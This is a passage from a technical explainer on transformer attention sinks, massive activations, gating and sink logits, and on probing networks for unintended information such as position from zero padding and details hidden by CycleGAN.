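Suppose a text contains a sink with logit b and 1,023 other tokens with logit 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the sink's weight is exp(b) / (exp(b) + 1,023). For a weight of 99%, exp(b) must be 99 × 1,023 = 101,277, so b must be about 11.5. If the ordinary values have length 1 and the sink's value has length 0.05, the output's length is at most 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.06. The head can still respond when a relevant token appears, since a token with a logit of about 16.1 would get 99% of the weight. The sink needs a higher logit in a longer text. A logit of about 6.5 gives it 99% of the weight when there are 7 other tokens, but with about 101,000 others, even a logit of 11.5 gives it only half.

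Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that the small value in step 2 is unavoidable. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value is longer than V, and the output is at most δ long, then the length of the sink's value satisfies

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.06. A head could in principle do without a sink by spreading its weight over values that cancel out. To see which solution a head learns, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and to copy all other tokens. In every run they tested, the head learned a sink with a value near zero.

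### From BERT to register tokens

In BERT, a language model from 2018, many heads gave most of their weight to markers that carry no meaning, such as the one that separates two passages. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023, while looking for a way to run language models on endless text. A program can save memory by discarding the keys and values of the oldest tokens. The researchers found that performance collapsed when the program discarded those of the first few tokens, and that generation stayed stable when it kept them.

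The same year, Darcet and colleagues studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In these models, patches of plain background can attract much of the attention. They added register tokens, which have no content and give the network somewhere else to store information, and these absorbed much of the attention. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, the extreme outliers in language models, and found them largely on the tokens that act as attention sinks.

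*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that sinks are common in LLaMA and other widely used language models, where the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

### Measuring sinks

The simplest measurement is each head's attention weight on the first token, averaged over many queries and texts. Researchers often summarise a network by its sink ratio, the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a measure tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparing two networks requires texts of equal length.

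Sinks can also form on other tokens. Su and colleagues describe a more general rule, which adds up the weight each token receives from all queries and flags any token whose total exceeds the average by some large factor, for example 1,000. Each query distributes a total weight of 1, so the average is always 1 and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. A factor of 1,000 therefore cannot flag any sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

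The second measurement is the length of the sink's value vector, because a head that puts high weight on the first token might still be adding something useful from it. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, divides the average length of the value vector at the first position by the average length from the fifth position onward in the same head. A ratio well below 1 suggests that weight on the first token contributes little. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is also unusually short. The first token still gets high logits because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

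One way to detect massive activations is to record the largest absolute activation at each layer and compare it with the typical one. Another measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the activations after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises steeply when a few values are extreme.

The last measurement needs only the weights of the network. The logit can be written as x_i · M x_j / √d, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K is the query–key matrix. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits M into a sum of simple pieces, so that

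x_i · M x_j = Σ_m σ_m (u_m · x_i)(w_m · x_j).

Each singular value σ_m measures how strongly a feature u_m of the querying token combines with a feature w_m of the other token. If the largest singular value is far above the rest, a single feature can switch the head between adding nothing and performing its function. Fesser and colleagues found such a dominant singular value in heads they had trained to output zero under a given condition. They caution that neither a dominant singular value nor a massive activation is enough on its own to show that a head is adding nothing.

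### Where massive activations come from

After a different team described massive activations in 2024, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how they form in the Llama and Qwen language models. These models normalise a token's vector before each block of calculations, then add the block's unnormalised output to the original vector. The normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, as pixel normalisation does in image generators.

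The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, and an attention layer applies the same linear calculation to it in every text. In the early layers this moves the token's vector towards one direction. A feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, then multiplies two projections of the vector. A few channels of its output are roughly proportional to (s · h)², where s is that direction and h is the normalised vector. A vector that aligns with s ten times as strongly produces an output a hundred times as large in those channels, and the first token's values there jump into the thousands. Later blocks usually contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to these channels, so these massive activations persist until a block near the end subtracts them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, they appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72.

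Suppose a token with a massive activation has a vector of 4,096 entries, one equal to 4,000 and the others about 1. The root mean square is about 4,000/√4,096 = 62.5, and normalisation divides every entry by it, so the massive activation becomes 64 and the others become about 0.016. The StyleGAN droplet relies on the same arithmetic, but across the positions in a feature map instead of the channels of one token. The small entries contained most of what distinguished the token from others, so after normalisation all tokens with massive activations look nearly the same. Their keys are also nearly the same, which gives the heads a target that does not depend on the text.

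Sun and colleagues placed each token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and line breaks can develop them later because, in some early-layer heads, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

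### Whether sinks need massive activations

This account suggests that massive activations exist because they help create sinks. To test the connection, Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training, changing one design choice each time. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better), the sink ratio, and the largest activation.

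| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, calculated from the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
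| Gate on each head, the same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation reduced the largest activation by between 86% and 98%, yet the sinks remained. Training only on predictions far into a text cut the sink ratio from 46% to 13% but made the largest activation ten times as large. So sinks can exist without massive activations, and larger activations don't necessarily mean more sinks.

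Attention sinks and massive activations still seem to be related in an ordinary transformer. Restricting input normalisation to queries and keys left hardly any massive activations, which Sun and colleagues take as confirmation that the network produces them mainly to influence queries and keys. On this reading, the sink is the workaround, and massive activations are a convenient way to build it, which training replaces with another way when the architecture blocks them. In the network with the bounded function, they found that the first token still served as a stable reference point, but the network distinguished it in some other way.

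The rise to 38,470 is harder to explain on this reading. Perhaps nothing stops massive activations from growing once they are large enough, since normalisation makes a value of 40,000 almost indistinguishable from one of 4,000. This is supported by another run, in which switching off weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, raised the largest activation above 12,000 while the sink ratio fell to 34%.

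Sinks were more common in the runs that went well. With poorly chosen learning rates the sink ratio dropped, and with twice as much training data it rose to 63% while perplexity improved to 9.5. Finding attention sinks in a transformer is therefore no reason to suspect a bug in the code. If sinks are a workaround, the flaw is in the standard architecture. Sun and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so differences of 0.1 in perplexity may be due to chance, but the changes in the other two columns are probably too large to be.

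### Gates that switch a head off

If sinks exist because a head cannot output zero, they should disappear once it can. One way to allow this is to multiply the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The network calculates the gate from the current token's vector, so it can switch the head off for some tokens and leave it on for others.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained with such gates on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks and performed consistently better. The researchers attribute the improvement to two effects of the gate, which makes the calculation more flexible and keeps most outputs close to zero, so the improvement does not isolate how much the sinks had hurt performance.

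Sun and colleagues confirmed the effect on sinks in the experiment above, where a gate on each head reduced the sink ratio from 46% to about 6%. It also reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, but perplexity did not improve. With a separate gate for every channel, the sink ratio was 4.5% and perplexity was 10.0. The gate had to respond to the context, as the table shows, and act on heads individually, since one gate shared by all the heads left a sink ratio of 31%. This supports the workaround explanation, because extra parameters did not remove the sinks unless they formed a gate that could do what the sinks did. Sun and colleagues call sinks "a learned workaround" for the missing gate.

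### Sink logits and gpt-oss-20b

A simpler change leaves the output alone and alters the softmax. In a 2023 blog post, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to its denominator so that a head could output nothing. The more general version adds a learned number for each head, the sink logit b:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

The weights on the tokens now add up to less than 1. The rest goes to what Wang calls a phantom, a key that belongs to no token, with its value fixed at zero. In the earlier example, b = 11.5 would send 99% of the weight to the phantom, and the first token could keep an ordinary value.

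Wang trained small language models with and without sink logits, using the same data in the same order, and made three runs at each size. This is matched retraining with the suspected constraint removed. For one run at each of two sizes, he measured where the weight went:

| Model | Weight on first token | Relative length of its value | Weight on phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, standard | 6.0% | 0.42 | – |
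| 124 million parameters, sink logit | 0.5% | 0.99 | 31% |
| 350 million parameters, standard | 11% | 0.36 | – |
| 350 million parameters, sink logit | 0.7% | 1.01 | 53% |

The sink disappeared, and the first token's value returned to normal length. The phantom also received far more weight than the first token had in the standard models, so a standard model probably has more weight to get rid of than the first token receives. Another of Wang's measurements supports this. In the standard model with 124 million parameters, 36% of the weight fell on the quarter of tokens with the shortest values in each head, compared with 20% with a sink logit.

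A network that relies on tokens with short values is vulnerable to anything that disturbs those values. Wang added fragments of values from unrelated texts to the shortest quarter of the values, each fragment 0.4 times as long as a typical value. This raised the standard model's loss by 0.110, but raised the loss of the model with a sink logit by only 0.021.

The sink logit gave only a small benefit in normal use. It reduced the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million the average reduction was 0.0103, but the three runs gave 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Wang suggests that the benefit shrank between 10 and 124 million parameters because larger standard models imitate the missing mechanism better.

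OpenAI built sink logits into gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights it released in 2025. In gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two, half of the 24 layers can attend only to nearby tokens. Wang found that these layers put 48% of their attention weight on the phantom and 0.3% on the first token, whose value vector has normal length. The layers that can attend to the whole text put 34% on the phantom, but six of these twelve layers also put between 9% and 17% on the first token. Its value vector there is 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as usual, so these six layers seem to use the first token for its content. Someone who measured only the attention weights would have mistaken this for a way of adding nothing.

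Wang did not measure massive activations, but *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), by much of the team behind the gated attention study, reports that gpt-oss has none. gpt-oss still has what the paper calls residual sinks, a few channels that are consistently large across inputs. The paper argues that these also work through normalisation, by rescaling the other channels. If so, the sink logit removed one reason for extreme activations but left another in place. Wang had no version of gpt-oss-20b without sink logits for comparison, so his measurements do not show whether the sink logits improved its loss.

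Wang also trained a network with a gate on each value, calculated from the value itself. That network still gave 7.1% of its attention weight to the first token, and the value there had ordinary length, but its gate was nearly closed. In a network with gates, a working sink will therefore look like ordinary attention unless the value's length is measured after the gate.

### A proof that softmax can force a sink

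These experiments show that sinks are common under softmax and rare when a head has another way to output zero, but not that a softmax network must have them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary in such networks for one kind of task.

Each text in this task begins with an empty start token, followed by tokens that contain random numbers. One of these later tokens is a trigger. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo chose the task to resemble the behavior of heads found in real models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code and attends to the first token in Wikipedia text.

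The idea of the proof can be seen in a text with a start token, ordinary tokens A and B, and a trigger T:

1. At B the output must be zero. Suppose the head nevertheless gives A a weight of 0.3 there.
2. A's contribution, 0.3 times its value, must then be close to zero, so the value matrix must turn A into almost nothing. (Ran-Milo rules out the possibility that several contributions cancel by working back to very short texts.)
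3. At T the output must include a third of A. But the head uses the same value matrix at every position, so A contributes almost nothing there either, whatever weight it gets.
4. Two texts that differ only in A would therefore get nearly the same output at T, although the correct outputs differ.

To avoid the contradiction, the head must keep its weight off ordinary tokens except at the trigger, so the weight has to go to the start token. For any small ε, a single-layer softmax network whose worst error is low enough must, on nearly all texts, give the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger. For networks with several attention layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

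He also shows that a head can solve the task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, in which the weight a_ij is ReLU(s_ij) divided by the number of tokens so far, not counting the start token. These weights do not have to sum to 1 and can all be zero. When he trained both kinds of network on texts of 16 tokens, the softmax network gave the start token almost all the weight except at the trigger. The ReLU network gave it almost none and was about as accurate. He did not measure massive activations or train a language model, so the experiments do not show how ReLU attention would affect massive activations or language-model loss.

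The proof assumes networks made only of attention layers, an empty start token, random content, and an output that must be almost exactly zero even in the worst case. In a real language model, a small output may be harmless, and later layers can correct for it. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, a softmax model trained only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144 had a sink ratio of 5.8% and a perplexity of 10.0, slightly better than the standard model's. Either language modelling rarely needs the strict behaviour in the proof, or some sinks had moved to tokens that the sink ratio does not count.

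*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai et al., 2026) derives a similar result without a trigger. Suppose the sink's value vector has length at most c₀, and every other value vector has a component of at least c₁ along one shared direction, so they cannot cancel each other. If the output has length at most δ, the sink's attention weight must be at least (c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁). With c₁ = 1 and c₀ = δ = 0.05, this minimum is about 90%.

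Luo and colleagues also studied a recent architecture in which the constraint applies twice. It uses a second softmax to decide how much each layer should take from each earlier layer, so those weights must also sum to 1. When they continued training a small Llama model with this architecture, its sinks became stronger, its largest activation rose from under 5 to as much as 28, and kurtosis rose from about 3 to more than 50 in most layers. The baseline figures are surprisingly low compared with the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in other Llama models, so the two teams may have measured different quantities. Luo and colleagues then added a phantom to both softmaxes and lowered the weight of layers whose heads relied on it most. Across three models, this reduced the largest activation by 82% on average and kurtosis by 96%, compared with the architecture that had two ordinary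 softmaxes.

### Sinks that limit mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they prevent tokens from mixing too much. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging tends to make the tokens alike. For example, suppose two tokens have the numbers 10 and 0, and each layer replaces each number with 75% of itself plus 25% of the other. The difference halves at every layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.01, and later layers can hardly distinguish the tokens. If sinks reduce the share taken from the other token to 0.25%, the difference after ten layers is still about 9.5.

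This is compatible with calling sinks a workaround. On both views, a head often needs to leave a token's vector unchanged, which it can do with a sink under softmax or with a gate instead. The gated models had few or no sinks and performed at least as well, so the network seems to need a way to leave vectors unchanged, but not the sink. That fits the definition of a workaround, which can be useful as long as the flaw remains. The two views would conflict if removing sinks hurt performance even when heads had another way to output zero.

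In vision transformers, some heads with sinks add the same substantial vector to many tokens instead of adding nothing, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They examined the sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, using the length of the value and the stable rank of the head's output. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, and it equals 1 when every token receives a multiple of the same vector. In early and middle layers, they found sinks whose values were less than a fifth of the normal length, as expected if the head is adding nothing. In deeper layers, they found sinks with values of normal length and a stable rank of about 1, so these heads were broadcasting.

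They then altered the sinks' values and measured how much the final representation of the image changed. When a sink's value vector was already short, setting it to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value changed the representation a lot. For the broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero changed the representation substantially. Replacing it with the sink's value from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value, so these heads seem to broadcast largely the same vector for every image. That vector may therefore act more like a constant that the network adds than a summary of the image.

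A version of DINOv2-G with register tokens still had both kinds of sink, mostly on the registers, so the registers had moved the sinks without removing the need for them.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a smaller vision transformer in four versions. One had gates, another had a separate path for sharing information among all tokens and a penalty that discouraged attention heads from broadcasting, and a third had both. They counted the broadcasting sinks and tested the learned representations on classifying images (ImageNet, scored by per cent correct) and outlining objects (VOC, scored up to 100 by overlap with the correct outline).

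| Version | Broadcasting sinks per image | ImageNet | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Gates | 3.80 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Shared path and penalty | 0.04 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Gates, shared path and penalty | 0.53 | 60.6 | 61.0 |

Gates eliminated the sinks that add nothing, which had occurred 0.25 times per image, but broadcasting sinks became about forty times as common. Someone counting all sinks together would have concluded that the gates had made the problem worse, although ImageNet accuracy rose slightly. The version with the fewest broadcasting sinks had the worst representations on both tests.

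## Probing for information the network was not meant to have

Droplets and massive activations are easy to find because they are so large, but a workaround can also consist of activations of ordinary size. In the mirrored-arrow example, the network has to compute whether someone mirrored the picture, and the activations that encode the answer need not be large. But a network that compensates for a flaw needs information that a sound network could do without, and a probe can look for that information directly.

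### How to run a probe

1. Name a variable that the network would need only if it were working around the suspected flaw.
2. Collect inputs for which the value of this variable is known. It should be unrelated to the correct answer, or the probe may succeed by reading the answer instead.
3. Freeze the network, so that its weights cannot change, and record its activations at one layer.
4. Train a probe to predict the variable from those activations, and test it on new inputs.
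5. Repeat this with controls, such as the raw inputs, an untrained network with the same architecture, and a network retrained without the flaw.

The simplest probe is a single linear unit, which predicts one value of the variable if its output is positive and the other if it is negative.

In the arrow example, the variable is the cue c. The tester can mirror a random half of the pictures and record which ones. The buggy network needs c and the corrected one does not, but the corrected one might encode it anyway, because the cue is in the picture and many features useful for other purposes respond to it. Suppose a probe detects mirroring with 88% accuracy in the buggy network, 70% in the corrected one and 68% in an untrained one. The bug can then account for at most 18 points, the difference between the buggy and corrected networks.

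### How a convolutional network can locate things

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so if an object moves to the right, its activations move with it and otherwise stay the same. Designers want this when a network should recognize a cat wherever it appears. This is less useful for a network that has to mark the road and the sky, because knowing how high up a grey patch is in the picture would help tell them apart.

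The exception is the border. So that the output of a layer is as large as its input, the code usually surrounds each feature map with zeros, which is called zero padding. Take a row in which every activation is 5 and a filter that adds up three neighbouring values:

| | At the border | 2nd position | 3rd position | 4th position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one layer | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
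| After two layers | 25 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| After three layers | 65 | 110 | 130 | 135 |

The input is the same at every position, but after three layers each of the first three positions has a unique value. Each additional layer extends the effect one position inward.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether trained networks contain position information in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They froze two networks trained to recognise objects, VGG16 and the much deeper ResNet-152. They took the feature maps from five stages of each, resized them to a common grid and stacked them. They then trained a probe, a single convolutional layer with filters 3 positions wide and no padding, to produce a fixed pattern from the stacked maps.

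The five patterns were a steady change in brightness from left to right, a change from top to bottom, a bright spot in the centre, horizontal stripes and vertical stripes. The target was the same for every picture, so a picture's content was of little help to the probe. The researchers trained the probe on 10,533 photographs and tested it on others. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts all positions in the right order of brightness and about 0 if it guesses. As a control, they trained the same probe on the pixels alone.

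| Target | Pixels alone | VGG16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Top to bottom | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Central spot | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Horizontal stripes | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The 0.13 in the second row may be due to bright skies. But the pictures' content can't explain the two networks' scores, because the probe did even better on blank pictures. ResNet-152 reached 0.99 for the left-to-right pattern on plain white ones. The stripes were harder, probably because the probe had only one layer to turn a steady change in position into a repeating pattern.

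When Islam and colleagues probed the five stages of VGG16 separately, the left-to-right score rose from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66 at the later ones. We would expect this rise if position information starts at the border and moves inward. The later stages also give the probe more feature maps to use, but the score still rose between the last two stages, which have the same number.

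These scores depend on the probe as well as the network. On VGG16, the probe scored 0.54 when its filters were 1 position wide and 0.83 when they were 7 positions wide. A probe can also supply the position information itself. Padding the probe on the pixels with one ring of zeros raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40. A test for position therefore needs either a probe without padding or a measurement of what the probe scores without the network.

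### Taking the padding away

To find out where the position information came from, Islam and colleagues removed all padding from VGG16 and trained a new probe. The left-to-right score fell from 0.74 to 0.38, and the score for the central spot fell from 0.81 to 0.36, which shows that padding supplied much of the information. The network kept the weights it had learned with padding, so the test doesn't show what it would have learned without it.

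They also trained VGG16 from scratch with and without padding. Without padding, the network's outlines of objects overlapped less with the correct ones, falling from 23.1% to 12.3%. Its score for finding the most eye-catching object fell from 0.78 to 0.36 out of 1 on one collection of photographs. They took this as further evidence that padding supplies position information that such tasks need.

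However, removing the padding also makes every feature map smaller. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) measured how much this can matter in a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They pasted small pictures onto a larger canvas and trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, to outline them. On a white canvas, the network scored 58.6 with zero padding and 9.6 without. When they enlarged the shrunken feature maps to their usual size, the network without padding scored 49.2, so about four fifths of the drop came from the smaller maps. The large drops in the earlier study may have had the same cause, so they are poor evidence that the networks needed position information.

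The follow-up also contains a better comparison, in which the main difference between the networks was what surrounded the feature maps. The researchers trained a five-layer network to recognise objects with each kind of padding, froze it, and probed its last layer:

| Padding | Left to right | Central spot |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Zeros, with a correction for the missing values | 0.42 | 0.60 |
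| Values from the opposite edge | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| The edge value repeated | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| A mirror image of the nearby values | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The baseline in the last row is well above zero. Zero padding adds about 0.2 to it in both columns, while mirrored padding adds almost nothing. Using values from the opposite edge ranks second among the padding types, perhaps because those values seldom match their new neighbours and so leave a sudden jump at the border.

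A network without padding might get its remaining position information from the resizing of feature maps. Islam and colleagues point out that resizing can misalign the maps slightly, by an amount that varies across the picture, and that a network could learn to infer position from the misalignment.

### Whether position helps

If position information is a workaround for filters that treat all positions alike, it should help with tasks that depend on position. Islam and colleagues trained DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel of a picture, on street scenes. It scored 74.0 with zero padding, 73.9 with mirrored padding and 69.1 with no padding. In the outermost 5% of the picture, the scores were 72.6, 71.9 and 63.7. They conclude that position information from zero padding helps everywhere in the picture, but mirrored padding scored only 0.1 points lower overall, even though it supplied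 hardly any position information in the other experiment. Most of the loss without padding probably has other causes, such as filters that cannot be centred on the pixels at the edge.

Mirrored padding beat zero padding in all six comparisons on recognising textures such as gravel or fabric, where position is irrelevant. With ResNet-50, for example, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.0% on one dataset. Position information looks like an unwanted by-product of the padding in this task, though the two kinds of padding also differ in other ways.

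The same study estimated how much of the latent space encodes location. The researchers compared pairs of pictures that shared only the location of the pasted object and measured how strongly each activation correlated across the pairs. For networks that outlined objects on a black canvas, the estimated share of dimensions encoding location was 15.2% with zero padding and 12.7% without. The estimate passes the correlations through a softmax, which gives every property a positive share whether or not the network encodes it, so only the differences are informative. The researchers also caution about the absolute numbers.

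### Position after global pooling

Many networks for recognising objects end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. A high value has the same effect on the average wherever it is in the map, so pooling should erase information about position.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, pasted small pictures into one cell of a black grid and trained an 18-layer network to name the cell from the pooled averages. It was right every time, even on a 7×7 grid. They then trained a network that shuffled the averages at random before its last layer. Its accuracy was 79% on a 3×3 grid, 38% on 5×5 and 21% on 7×7. Shuffling had less effect when the task was to name the object, with accuracy on the 7×7 grid falling from 82% to 70%.

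Information about position can survive averaging because different channels can respond to objects in different places. If one channel is active only for objects at the top left and another only for objects at the top right, their averages show where the object is. Shuffling destroys this information because the last layer's inputs no longer show which average came from which channel.

The first network was trained to name the cell, so its perfect score shows only that pooled channels can hold this information, not that they normally do. The researchers also froze networks trained on ordinary object recognition or outlining and trained only a new final layer to name the cell. This layer could name the cell too, unless the researchers shuffled the channels. Someone looking for forbidden information should therefore also probe the layers after the step that is supposed to remove it.

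### Border units in a model of the mouse visual system

Padding can also distort the results when someone studies a network for another purpose. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a large network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to a video. They wanted to know whether the network resembles a visual system in its internal workings as well as in its outputs.

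They showed the network 88 videos of moving dots, lines and gratings, and recorded 2,000 units in each of several layers. They then mapped each layer's units, placing those with similar responses close together. In the eighth layer's map, one long arm contained units that responded strongly to every pattern, whatever direction it moved in, and the mouse's retina has no neurons like these.

Bertram and colleagues traced the arm to the padding at the edges of the feature maps. When they sampled units only from central positions, the arm disappeared. A general rise in activity at the start of each video, which could have been mistaken for a property of how the layer processes time, also disappeared. They found a similar arm, also made of border units, in another team's network.

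Nothing suggests that this arm is a workaround. According to the researchers, the attention layer in the next stage can filter out the border activity. A later convolution brings it back, but the final stage reads only from central positions. The padding therefore has a large effect on the latent space, but the network appears to discard it. The researchers kept the border units in their main analysis because they are part of the network's normal operation. Colouring each unit by its distance from the border is a simple precaution in any such analysis.

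### Transformers without position encodings

Attention compares the contents of tokens, but the formula itself does not depend on their order, so designers usually add a position encoding, such as a learned vector for each position. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) left this encoding out in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*.

The researchers' language models with 1.3 billion parameters worked almost as well without position encodings. Perplexity was 13.10 without them and 13.05 with learned ones, though the best of the other methods reached 12.51. The researchers then froze the models and trained a probe, a small two-layer network, at each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token was in. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. By the fourth layer it could locate tokens, and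 by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as in the model with learned encodings.

One model receives position with the input, while the other has to compute it, so the two differ in where the information first appears. A probe at the middle layer alone would not have distinguished them, because position is useful to both. Probing every layer, not just the one with the highest score, therefore helps to find a workaround for missing information.

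Haviv and colleagues suggest that the model infers how many tokens precede each one from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They tested this with a model that fills in missing words and has no causal mask. Every token in that model receives information from all the others, so the model has no way to recover their order without position encodings. Its perplexity was 147 without the encodings and about 4 with them.

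### Information hidden in an output

The architecture happened to supply the information in these examples, but a loss function can also require a network to pass on information that its designer did not intend it to keep. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, trains one network, G, to turn a picture x of one kind into a picture G(x) of another kind, and a second network, F, to turn it back. Part of the loss penalises any difference between F(G(x)) and x. In one application, G turns aerial photographs into street maps. Using this loss assumes that a street map contains enough information to recover the photograph, which is false because the map does not show details such as the vents on a roof.

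In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler reported that such details still reappeared in the recovered photographs. The first network had learned to add a fine-grained pattern to the map that was almost invisible to people, and the second network could recover the details from it. A map of 256×256 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers. If each can be raised by one brightness step without anyone noticing, the map can hide 196,608 yes-or-no answers.

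This fits the definition of a workaround well, because training would not lead G to hide anything if the loss did not require the impossible. The variable to probe for is any detail of the photograph that a map should not contain, and a map drawn by a person would serve as a control. In most cases a probe shows only that the information can be extracted. Here the second network already acts as the probe, and because its output is part of the loss, the trained system clearly uses the hidden pattern.

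### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can succeed even if the network has not learned to use the information. The probe may have memorised its training examples, the architecture may supply the information without any training, or the information may be present but have no effect on the network's answers. Each possibility has its own control.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for the first problem in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it, which the probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity, their name for the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, measures how much the real result depends on the network's representation. For the position example, one could assign every word a random number from 0 to 1,023 and train Haviv and colleagues' probe to predict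 it. If the probe did this nearly as well as it predicted real positions, the original result would be weak evidence that the network represents position.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, took a different precaution against memorising. They trained their position probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on sequences of the digits 0 to 4, so memorising the training sequences could not help it.

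For the second problem, the control is an untrained network. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, gave random vectors to an untrained transformer with random weights. A probe could still estimate each token's position in a 512-token sequence, with a smaller average error than the 128 positions that come from always guessing the middle. The probe did better when the transformer had more layers.

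The explanation is simple. With small random weights, all the attention logits are close to zero, so each token attends about equally to itself and every token before it. The output at position m is then roughly an average of m unrelated vectors. If each entry of these vectors has a variance of 1, each entry of the average has a variance of

1 + 1 + … + 1 (m times) / m² = 1/m.

The variance is 1 at position 1, 0.25 at position 4 and 0.01 at position 100. Between positions 100 and 101 it changes by only about 0.0001, which may be why Haviv and colleagues' probe became less precise further into the text. In a model without a causal mask, every output is an average of all the vectors, so the variance is the same at every position and cannot be used to tell positions apart. Chi and colleagues found the same decline in the lowest layer of a fully trained model, but higher layers did not follow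 it.

Zuo and colleagues describe another trace that arises without training. The averages at positions 4 and 5 have four vectors in common, so they are similar. If the vectors are all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and attention is equal, then the averages at positions m and n, with m smaller than n, have a dot product of 1/n and lengths of 1/√m and 1/√n. Their cosine similarity is therefore

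(1/n) / (1/√m · 1/√n) = √(m/n).

The similarity is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, and 0.71 for positions 4 and 8. It falls with distance, so it could reveal the order of the tokens.

They measured this by calculating how often a token's vector was more similar to that of a nearer earlier token than to that of a more distant one. Guessing would give about 0.5. In six-layer transformers for reversing a string of digits, the score after the last layer was 0.99 before training and 0.83 after it. Training also lowered the score on the three other tasks they tried. So the networks did not learn this trace of position. Training may have taught later layers to read it, but a high score in a trained network is not evidence of that. The pattern disappeared when the random starting weights were unusually large, so an untrained baseline should use the same initialization settings as the trained network.

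The variance argument predicts that the size of a token's vector indicates its position, but size was a less reliable guide in trained networks. In one example, the order was reversed in the last layer. Both traces can be present in the same network, and neither account establishes which one a trained language model relies on.

The same reasoning applies to images. The filter in the table of 5s marked the distance from the border without having learned anything. An untrained VGG16 with zero padding is therefore the natural baseline for the scores in Islam and colleagues' first study, and only the part of a score above that baseline could be due to training.

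### Removing the information

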